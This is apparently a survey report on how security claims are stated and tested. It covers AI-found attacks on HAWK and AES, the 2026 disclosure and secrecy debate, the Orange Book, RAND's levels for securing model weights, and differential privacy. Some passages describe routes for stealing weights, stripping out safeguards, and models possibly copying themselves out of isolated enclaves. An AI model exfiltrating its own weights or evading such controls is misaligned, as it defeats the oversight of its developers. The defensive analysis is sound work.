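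For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, the original lattice has 1,024 dimensions and the second has 512. The second lattice is also so close to a square grid that an earlier technique by Léo Ducas reduces the task to finding shortest vectors in 257 dimensions. This saves a lot of computation, because the work needed to find them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page lists both Ducas and Pulles among HAWK's submitters, so two of the attack's main components came from HAWK's own team.

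HAWK's security proof, like ML-KEM's, is conditional. It shows only that forging signatures is at least as hard as a certain lattice problem. The attack exploits a weakness in the lattice, so it does not contradict the proof.

### What the attack cost and what it changed

The Hacker News (2026) gives the estimated work needed to recover a key before and after the attack. HAWK-256 is a deliberately small version that the designers published as a target for attackers. Its figures are in units of work larger than a gate.

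| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Fall in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HAWK-256 (challenge only) | 2^64 | 2^38 | 41% |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 gates | 2^108 gates | 28% |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 gates | 2^182 gates | 37% |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack on HAWK as effectively cutting the scheme's key strength in half. The attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem, but it reduces the bits of security by less than half. Even so, the estimated computation needed to attack HAWK-512 fell by a factor of about four trillion.

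Nobody can carry out 2^108 operations, so both full-size versions remain impractical to attack, but the security claim still failed. HAWK's designers had aimed HAWK-512 at NIST's category 1, which requires 2^143 gates, and HAWK-1024 at category 5, which requires 2^272. Judged by gate counts alone, HAWK-512 no longer reaches any category and HAWK-1024 drops to category 2. Because the claim included a number, researchers could refute it long before anyone could forge a signature with a full-size key.

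The designers could have repaired HAWK by doubling its parameters. They said on NIST's mailing list that this and the other straightforward repairs would make the scheme uncompetitive, because its main attraction was efficiency.

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify the attack, and using the model cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with mathematical software and access to published papers. One copy rejected the central idea as infeasible before another got it to work. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

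Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and posted it on NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. According to the newsletter qtonicquantum, an outside cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the post. The designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics, so the 17-hour gap is weak evidence of how fast experts can evaluate such an attack. There was also little to dispute, because the designers had defined the scheme exactly and stated its claimed strength in their submission, and the attack needs only a public key, which everyone has.

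### Three other attacks

The word "attack" covers results of very different weight, and it helps to ask of each one which claim it refuted.

| Attack | What it refuted | What it left standing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SIKE, 2022 | the whole security claim | nothing of practical use |
| HAWK, July 2026 | the claimed strength of both full-size versions | full-size keys, which nobody can yet break in practice |
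| 7 of AES-128's 10 rounds, July 2026 | the estimated cost of attacking a weakened cipher | the full cipher |
| Module lattices, November 2026 | a belief about how security grows with size | ML-KEM at its standard sizes |

SIKE was a candidate for setting up shared keys in the same NIST process that produced ML-KEM. In 2022, after years of public review, cryptographers found an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Even NIST's lowest security category requires that an attack take far more computation than that. No AI model was involved, so a hardness assumption could fail suddenly and completely even before AI cryptanalysis.

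AES is at the other extreme. It encrypts a block by repeating a scrambling step called a round, ten times in the version with 128-bit keys. Cryptographers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's security margin. Mythos made the best known type of attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, which reduces the work required by 8 to 10 bits.

Attacks of this type store a large table of intermediate results computed from one end of the cipher and look for matches with results computed from the other end. In the earlier version, the attacker had to try 256 possible values of one quantity when searching the table. Mythos found a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess it. Computing the fingerprint takes extra work, but the model found other savings to make up for it.

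The attacker must also obtain the encryption of about 2^105 blocks of their choosing under a single key, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion blocks per second. Earlier attacks had already reached seven rounds, so the full cipher's margin is still three rounds.

### Why one attack was easier to check than another

A sceptic can test the HAWK attack without understanding it. They generate a new pair of HAWK-256 keys and give Anthropic's program only the public key. After about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, the program returns a signing key. The sceptic signs a message with that key, and the attack has worked if the reference version of HAWK from the NIST process accepts the signature.

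The program produces 592 bytes of equivalent signing material rather than recovering the 96-byte seed from which the owner generated the secret key. This makes no difference, because a signature scheme is meant to stop forgeries, and the forged signatures are valid.

This test covers only HAWK-256, since the published program rejects keys of any other size. The figures of 2^108 and 2^182 for the larger versions depend on mathematical analysis. For those versions, the HAWK team, which had a strong incentive to look for a mistake, confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the lattice problem.

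Anthropic's code runs the complete AES attack only on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, which has about 17 million possible keys. For the real seven-round cipher, the code measures individual steps, and the researchers used those measurements to calculate how much computation the whole attack would take. That total could be wrong even if each step works, for example because the steps don't fit together or because someone undercounted an operation. The range of 200 to 800 reflects different ways of measuring the running time.

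Mythos produced the main idea after three days and finished refining it a few days later. Two researchers then spent several hundred hours over nearly a month becoming confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers and had to learn the field as they went, so specialists might have been quicker. But Anthropic has since seen the same pattern with another cipher, LEA. Mythos found an attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. This result is newer, and Anthropic's researchers haven't yet worked out all the details, but the company is already confident in it because they can pick a random key and watch the attack recover it.

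Machine-checked proofs could replace some of this work. People would still have to confirm that the theorem describes the attack they care about. Popek's formula for leak-free kernels shows how easily that can go wrong.

Claimed attacks also need checking, because some are false. Daniel Simon's quantum algorithm for lattice problems needs a large quantum computer, so nobody could run it, and outsiders had to refute it with a proof.

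### The November 2026 lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, including some versions of the Module-LWE problem that ML-KEM is based on. It had sent the results two weeks earlier to several outside cryptographers, who published their view, also on 30 November, in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

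Module lattices consist of polynomials, and cryptographers had believed that the bits of security would rise roughly in proportion to n, the length of those polynomials. Doubling n would then roughly double the bits. Under the new algorithm, the number of bits grows only like the square of the logarithm of n, provided that the number of polynomials stays the same. Going from n = 1,024 to n = 2,048 raises that square from 100 to 121, an increase of 21%. The attack's running time is therefore quasi-polynomial in n, and for very large n the attack is far faster than earlier ones.

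ML-KEM's polynomials have 256 coefficients in all three versions, so n isn't very large. The stronger versions use more polynomials instead of longer ones. At these sizes the new algorithm is far worse than the attacks cryptographers already knew. The review group calls the number of operations it needs "galactic", and estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. For comparison, an attacker could find the 256 random bits behind a single ML-KEM ciphertext by trying all 2^256 possibilities.

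The claim in the ML-KEM standard therefore still stands, but the designers' assumption that the extra structure of module lattices doesn't help attackers looks weaker. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks ignore this structure. The new algorithm exploits it, which shows that the structure can help a quantum attacker at some sizes. It is not yet known whether the structure can help at the sizes people use, and the review group expects someone to improve the algorithm soon.

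Ryan, who works at the security firm Trail of Bits, advises organisations that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, since a rushed change could introduce mistakes. The review group's advice is compatible with this but reflects somewhat more worry about the next few years. It recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, but with the highest security level each application can support, and it encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient.

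Anthropic found no attack for ordinary computers that was better than those already known on any mainstream lattice scheme. It also found no better quantum attack on lattices without the extra structure, which the review group treats as meaningful evidence that schemes using these lattices are secure.

### How long a security estimate lasts

Before the attack, 2^150 was a good-faith estimate of the work that the best public attack on HAWK-512 would take, but it was far higher than the work an attacker would actually need. Bits of security measure only the attacks that people have thought of, so their reliability depends on how thoroughly people have searched for better ones.

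AI models are now making that search much faster. In July 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich, three other universities and Anthropic released CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks. Each of the five models tested broke 65% to 86% of the schemes in the easier tier and six to 12 full-strength schemes in the harder one. The review group also mentions that OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. That refutation has already led to slightly faster attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers.

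The cryptographic claims were still valuable, because people learned that HAWK's estimate was wrong, and by how much, before anyone deployed the scheme. The attacks are a problem for the hardness assumptions, but they are also evidence that stating precise claims and inviting people to refute them works. This method depends on people being able to see the refutations.

### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot check

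On 2 December 2026 the NSA called for faster upgrades to post-quantum encryption, citing private disclosures by AI companies. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or quantify the resources an attack would require, and they are withholding their methods.

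Outsiders can't do much with this claim because they don't know which object it covers, whether the attacker needs a quantum computer, or how many bits of security have been lost. The best corroboration comes from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and valid. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the NSA had briefed the centre.

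The reassurances are equally hard to test. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the threat was, while bitcoin, which relies on digital signatures, plunged in price. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If that is accurate, whether there is "no immediate threat" depends partly on how much computing power other people have and what they know.

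The NSA also wanted the research itself to slow down. A Reuters story in Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. VandeHei reports the same request but was unsure whether every company had complied, and the joint statement does not mention a pause. The Reuters sources also said the NSA is considering further rules, including requiring security clearances for people who do sensitive work of this kind and giving the agency a first look at any significant result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

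### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Some secrecy is normal. Anthropic withheld the HAWK attack for at least four weeks and the lattice results for two, though neither threatened a system in use. A weakness in deployed cryptography justifies a longer delay, because the cryptography takes years to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their own moves to post-quantum cryptography but still expect them to last into the first half of 2027. If they published a working method tomorrow, attackers could use it long before most organisations finished upgrading. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to decide who sees such work and when.

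*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but objects to slowing discovery. Goldwasser argues that confidence in cryptography comes from surviving rigorous scrutiny, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that commercial interest. The security expert Christopher Soghoian similarly argues that foreign AI companies would be free to continue. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

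The proposed first look raises another problem, because the NSA breaks codes as well as helping to protect American systems. It could have reasons to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders would want. Similar suspicions slowed the adoption of DES, and Dual_EC_DRBG later gave people better grounds for them.

A company may be able to take a middle course by proving that it has an attack without publishing the method. It could do this by solving a small public challenge of the sort that Naor's ranking of assumptions favours. Anthropic, for instance, could have released forged HAWK-256 signatures and kept its program private. Outsiders would then have known which scheme was vulnerable and had some idea how badly. Rivals would have learned the same, and a hint about where to look can help them a lot. Van Gent and Pulles published their approach to attacking HAWK in May 2025, and about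 a year later a model needed only 60 hours to complete it.

Withholding a method until a fixed date therefore seems easier to defend than stopping the research. The NSA is urging people to move to new standards, and the main evidence for those standards is that capable attackers have tried to break them and failed. A pause stops some of the most capable attackers from adding to that evidence. For the same reason, the review group has asked AI companies to publish their failed attacks too, with what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each.

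Anthropic's first runs on AES show why the last item matters. The model reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. The researcher replied with a few short messages insisting on new ideas, and within days the model had improved on the best published attack. A company that stopped after the first runs could have truthfully announced that its model had failed to improve any attack on AES.

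## Government security standards for whole computer systems, from the Orange Book to AI model weights

A cipher is only a small part of a computer system, and governments have also tried to certify whole systems. In 1983 the US Defense Department published criteria for grading operating systems, the software that runs a computer's other programs and controls which files they can read. The criteria had strong official backing and did not have to cover AI, but they mostly failed. This suggests that the important distinction for standardisation may be between components and whole systems rather than between cryptography and AI. A system is harder to standardise than a component such as ML-KEM, which does one defined job, because it combines thousands of parts with people who install software, share passwords and want to get their work done.

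### How the Orange Book graded operating systems

Until the 1960s, most computers ran one job at a time in a locked room. Once several people could use a machine at once, the armed forces needed a way to keep Top Secret files from users cleared only for Secret. In 1972 a panel advising the Air Force proposed a "reference monitor", a mechanism that would check every request for data, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely. In effect, the panel wanted the security of a whole system to depend on one component.

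The monitor would enforce mandatory access control, in which the system labels every file and user, and file owners can't override the labels. Ordinarily, a file's owner decides who may read it. Under the labels, a user with Secret clearance can't open a Top Secret file. A program that holds Top Secret data also can't write to a Secret file, because a malicious program could otherwise copy the data to where users without Top Secret clearance could read it.

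*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces how the Defense Department gave up on commissioning secure systems and decided to grade commercial ones instead. An NSA centre issued the grading criteria in August 1983 as the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, soon known as the Orange Book after its cover. Lipner had reviewed the criteria before publication. A revised version became a Defense Department standard in 1985 (Chokhani, 1992).

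| Class | Main requirements added | Evaluations completed, 1984–98 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | none (for products that met no higher class) | not counted |
| C1 | users log in and can restrict access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | a log of each user's actions; new files contain no data left over from deleted ones | 32 |
| B1 | labels and mandatory access control | 28 |
| B2 | a formal model of the security policy; a search for hidden channels that could leak data | 6 |
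| B3 | a reference monitor small enough to analyse completely | 5 |
| A1 | a formal specification of the design, checked against the model | 4 |

The counts are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of some products. Towards the top of the scale, the requirements increasingly concerned evidence. An A1 system had the same security features as a B3 system, but its developer had to do more to show that the design was right. Drafts also contained a class A2, which required a proof about the source code. The final text reduced it to a speculative passage, and machine-checked proofs of software became practical only much later. No class specified how much effort an attack would take.

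### Why few products reached the top

The Orange Book's designers expected vendors to pass C2 quickly, add mandatory controls to reach B1, which they called "training wheels", and then build the really secure systems. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations in the table were at B2 or above.

Lipner mainly blames a lack of customers. In 1990, Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor because the market was too small. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, then gave it to a consulting company rather than continue selling it. Businesses didn't want mandatory controls, and even the military found them awkward. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on the model and found it almost unusable. Under the rules, for example, a program that has opened a Secret message can't send an unclassified reply. Designers could exempt certain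 "trusted" programs, but each exemption weakened the mathematical guarantee.

Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. An early draft had named real products as examples for each class, but the final text did not. IBM's access-control product RACF, a draft example for C2, received only a C1 in 1984, apparently because it didn't erase data from deleted files. The text made that requirement clear, but others were ambiguous. C2 required access controls on "named objects" such as files and programs, and people argued over whether this included the channels through which running programs exchange messages. An online forum for questions about the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. One evaluator wrote there in 1988 that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. The ML-KEM standard, by contrast, fixes ciphertext lengths exactly,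 so there is no room to argue over whether a ciphertext of 1,089 bytes is valid.

In 1987 the government adopted a less ambitious policy. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. The number of evaluated products grew, but vendors no longer started work on systems at B2 or above. Meanwhile, other countries had set up their own schemes, so vendors had to go through evaluation twice. The Common Criteria, an international scheme, replaced the Orange Book in 1999.

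### What a Common Criteria certificate means

The Orange Book's fixed packages of requirements suited few products other than operating systems. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor can instead write its own security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should withstand, the conditions it assumes and the security functions it provides. A laboratory then checks the product against that document, and an assurance level from 1 to 7 reflects how thorough the check was.

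A product can therefore be certified at a high level for a modest security claim. Suppose a vendor's security target assumes that everyone on the office network is friendly. The laboratory could examine the product very carefully, find that it meets the target, and certify it, even though one malicious employee could take it over. Trust Atlas' *Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408)* explains that a certificate shows that the product implements its security functions correctly, but not that they are the right functions.

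The certificate also covers only one version in one configuration. An evaluation often takes 12 to 24 months and costs from $100,000 to more than $1 million, and a software update may invalidate the result. A buyer may then have to choose between the version the laboratory examined and the one with the latest security fixes.

Customers can limit the vendor's freedom by writing a protection profile, a common set of requirements for one type of product. For national security systems, the US accepts only evaluations against approved profiles. But profiles can't ensure that a laboratory finds every flaw. In the late 1990s, independent researchers began publishing vulnerabilities in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products fared no better than others. The scheme's members eventually concluded that their detailed examinations brought no benefit, and switched to narrowly specified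 features with tests for each. By 2014, when the US scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost, evaluators had largely gone back to testing components after three decades of trying to certify whole systems.

### NIST's retreat from software standards

*NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2024) describes a similar retreat by NIST, which standardised AES and ML-KEM. Congress told NIST in 1965 to develop federal computing standards. It published 27 in the first decade and 97 in the second, on subjects from magnetic tape to programming languages. Between 1995 and early 2024 it added only seven, and it has withdrawn nearly all the old ones. Most of those it still maintains concern encryption, and the three it published in August 2024 are also cryptographic (ML-KEM and two signature schemes).

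For other software, NIST now offers voluntary frameworks that help organisations manage risk but let them set their own goals. Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, calls these "un-standards" because they don't make anyone's practice uniform. A 2018 Ohio law protects businesses from lawsuits over data breaches if their written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's, so two companies with very different protections could both qualify.

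Choi concludes that there may be no single standard of reasonable care for software, and that lawmakers should take NIST's retreat as a warning against uniform mandates. The retreat is weaker evidence for this than Choi suggests because, as Choi also reports, NIST lacked money and staff from the start, and Congress sharply cut its role in software from the late 1980s. But encryption standards survived the same cuts, which supports Choi's narrower point that software standards work best when their scope is small.

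Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, wrote the cybersecurity study for Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, a 2025 project that compared eight fields. He considers setting standards and testing systems against them "at best a partial success", but still the closest thing anyone has to an answer. He also warned that early design choices reflect the moment when people made them and are hard to undo later. The Orange Book, for example, was designed to protect classified files on shared mainframes, and vendors were still building mandatory controls years after it was clear that few customers would use them.

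Microsoft also contrasts cybersecurity with fields such as aviation and medicines, where products must pass strict tests before sale. In cybersecurity, so much depends on a system's surroundings that tests often inform people about risks rather than trigger enforcement. Microsoft sells AI systems and would benefit from lighter rules, but the history of the Orange Book partly supports its point.

### Whether an imperfect baseline is worth having

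Defenders of such schemes reply that a standard can improve ordinary systems even if it fails to produce secure ones. Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, argues in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber* that cybersecurity matured by turning best practice into adaptable standards, and that AI can do the same. The security site PostQuantum concedes in a 2026 article that independent security checks often fail, but credits them with ending reliance on the vendor's judgement alone.

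The Orange Book provides some evidence for this view. Most major vendors had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and the features it required are common today. Lipner accepts that the scheme looks more successful by this measure, but he leaves open whether vendors would have added the features anyway, and judges that it did more harm than good overall. The view is more convincing for careless mistakes and ordinary criminals than for determined attackers. An activity log and a proper login help against someone who guesses passwords, but a foreign intelligence service can look for a flaw that the laboratory missed.

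### RAND's five levels for model weights

In AI safety, the work closest to this tradition concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A frontier model's weights can fill several terabytes. GPT-4's training reportedly used $78 million of computing, but anyone who copies a model's weights can generate about a thousand words with it for well under a cent. That person can also escape the developer's monitoring and, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, remove safeguards built into the weights.

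*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | multifactor login; regular software updates |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
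| SL3 | crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | most top-priority operations by the most capable states | weights stored on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight layers |

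To choose the measures, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and military takeover. The experts scored how feasible each method was for each group of attackers, from 1 to 5. A defence against a method generally went into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. Eight of the methods were probably feasible only for states, so a company that prepared only for criminals might never consider them.

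The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and said nobody could yet achieve SL5.

A non-profit task force has since begun to write the missing standard. It published a preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026 and aims to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds requirements to an existing NIST catalogue of security measures. The model's weights would stay inside "weight enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connection, and only approved and signed code could run there.

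### Who would make developers comply

In another RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then outlined three compliance regimes for AI developers and compared them with self-regulation.

| Approach | Who must comply | Main sanctions | Security achieved, as the report rates it |
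| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | all developers of high-risk models | penalties, suspension of operations | high |
| Authorisation for federal use | developers whose models federal agencies use | loss of authorisation | medium |
| Certification by an industry consortium | developers who join | loss of the certificate, publicity | medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | nobody | none | low |

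The more secure options place a heavier burden on industry, from none under self-regulation to the heaviest under government enforcement. Mitch and colleagues recommend choosing by how dangerous the models are expected to be, with government enforcement for catastrophic risks. Under government enforcement, officials would inspect sites and try to break in. The "high" security rating for this option assumes that somebody can write requirements that keep out hostile states, which RAND's own experts couldn't agree on. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes a milder first step, in which NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would write voluntary security standards for frontier developers.

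### Which of the six conditions a weight-security standard meets

Work on weight security is strongest in its threat models, which describe specific kinds of attacker. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. That attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Anthropic's security standard for some of its models covers criminal groups, company insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but excludes states that develop new attacks for a particular target.

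The measure of strength is much weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Anthropic for promising to be "highly protected" against most attempts without setting a numerical threshold. RAND's levels are a ranking based on what RAND calls a "center of mass" of expert opinion. Measuring strength by the cost of an attack doesn't solve the problem, because a state can reuse tools it has already developed. A flaw that costs $500,000 to find might cost almost nothing to exploit against the next company.

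A model's weights are a file, so a developer can locate them and count the copies. This makes them easier to protect than the ideas behind the model, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. But a developer who claims the weights are safe must account for everything that could lead an attacker to them, including staff, buildings and suppliers. At SL3, RAND wants developers to monitor the supply chain for all of their equipment, including air conditioners.

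Theft of model weights is easy to confirm once a copy turns up, because anyone with the original can compare the two files. Until then, a successful theft can go unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025, although RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because most advanced intruders go undetected for years.

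Tests only partly show how secure a system will be in real use. If hired attackers fail to steal the weights in March, that shows only that one team failed with one set of methods. By June the developer may have new staff and software, and a state may have methods the team had never heard of. Using certified components doesn't prove that the whole system is secure either. The SL5 draft calls for two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites, both validated under a NIST standard, but it lists as an open question whether even several such devices in series would protect a long-distance link from state attackers.

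The definition captures the harm from a rival state copying a model, but not from a customer misusing the model through its ordinary interface. RAND includes distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the outputs of the old one, but an isolated vault can't prevent this if the developer sells those outputs. The SL5 draft also mentions models that might try to copy themselves out, but leaves specific measures against them to later versions.

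One requirement in the draft, a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, resembles a cryptographic claim. If the weights take up two terabytes and the link carries at most 100 kilobytes per second, copying them out would take about 231 days, even if the attacker controlled every computer inside. An inspector can measure the link without predicting what the attacker will try. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The draft requires developers to move larger amounts of data on encrypted disks, so they would still have to trust the people who carry the disks.

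## Differential privacy, an exact guarantee for training data

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't protect its training data. Language models can memorise passages of their training text, sometimes including personal details, and repeat them word for word. A customer may be able to extract these passages through the ordinary interface. Differential privacy limits this kind of leak, and it is probably the best example of a property of trained models that people can specify as exactly as a property of a cipher. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistics computed from databases.

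### What the definition promises

Suppose a developer trains a model on some dataset, and imagine that they had trained it on the same dataset with one record missing. Training involves random choices, so each dataset could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of outcomes A,

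P(outcome in A, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in A, without the record) + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped.

An outcome can be anything observable, such as the model correctly completing "Anna's phone number is". If a model trained without Anna's record would do this with a probability of one in a million, then with ε = 2 a model trained with her record would do it with a probability of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. The factor of 7.4 is e², which is about 7.39.

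The definition also limits how confident an attacker can become that the developer used Anna's record. If ε = 2 and we ignore δ, studying the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most 7.39. An attacker who starts out 1% sure has odds of 1 to 99, which can rise to 7.39 to 99, or a probability of about 7%. An attacker who starts out 50% sure can become at most 88% sure.

The δ term allows rare failures, which can be severe. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft guide for NIST, describes a program that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's data in full. This program can satisfy the definition if δ is larger than 1/n, so δ should be much smaller than 1/n.

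The threat model assumes a stronger attacker than ML-KEM's, one who may have the model's weights, know every other record in the dataset and have unlimited computing power. The proof needs no hardness assumption, so nobody can weaken the guarantee by discovering a faster algorithm, as happened to HAWK. In practice, the noise must come from a good random number generator. The guarantee also holds whatever people do with the model afterwards, as long as they don't go back to the original data. They can write any prompt or retrain the model on their own documents, and the same ε still applies to Anna's record.

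### Clipping and noise

A model learns in many small steps. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters that would reduce its error on that example. The usual private method, DP-SGD, alters this in two ways:

1. It clips each gradient, so that one longer than a fixed limit C shrinks to length C.
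2. It adds the clipped gradients together and then adds random noise in proportion to C, before updating the model.

If C is 1, the software leaves a gradient of length 0.8 unchanged. An unusual record, such as a phone number to which the model assigns a very low probability, might have a gradient of length 20, which the software divides by 20. The record can then shift the total by at most 1, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

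The noise level depends on C rather than on the number of examples, so noise matters less in large batches. If half a million gradients point the same way, their sum can be half a million times C, and the noise barely affects it. The model can therefore learn patterns that appear in many examples while learning very little from any single one.

Selecting the batches at random provides further protection, because the attacker doesn't know which steps used Anna's record. Each step still leaks a little, and software called a privacy accountant tracks the total. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so ten analyses with ε = 0.1 have a total ε of 1.

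### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters. It was then the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Developers more often apply the method only when they fine-tune an existing model, which may already have memorised private text. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives the guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^−10 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

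VaultGemma's δ is tiny, but it is still slightly larger than 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so 1/n is about 0.8 × 10^−10. The published ε and δ alone would therefore not rule out a program that publishes one random training sequence. This is less worrying than it sounds, because the kind of noise used in DP-SGD does not fail by releasing a whole record, but a reader has to know the method as well as the numbers to judge the guarantee.

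Google also tested VaultGemma directly for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50. Earlier Gemma models reproduced some of the text, but VaultGemma reproduced none that Google could detect.

Training with differential privacy greatly reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages.

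| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not explain the whole gap between it and VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what each model wrote was factually correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, between Gemma 3's 51.9% and GPT-2's 27.7%, but on science it scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2.

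### How an experiment refuted a published ε

A proof gives an upper limit on ε, and an experiment can show that the limit is false. The definition implies that an attack that tries to detect a record in the training data can't have a hit rate much higher than e^ε times its false alarm rate. If an attack does better, the claimed ε must be wrong.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a new training method called backpropagation clipping. Its designers had published code that learned to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. They claimed a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.21 with δ = 10^−5, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

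The auditors took one extra image of a digit, gave it the wrong label and drew a checkerboard pattern in the corner to make it stand out. They trained 100,000 models on the standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus the extra image. They guessed that a model had been trained on the image if its error on that image was below a threshold, which they had chosen using a separate set of models.

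They guessed "seen" for 4,922 of the models that had seen the image and for 174 of those that had not, a ratio of about 28. The claimed ε of 0.21 would allow a ratio of at most about 1.23. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, the ratio was at least 16, so ε was above 2.79, more than 13 times the claimed value.

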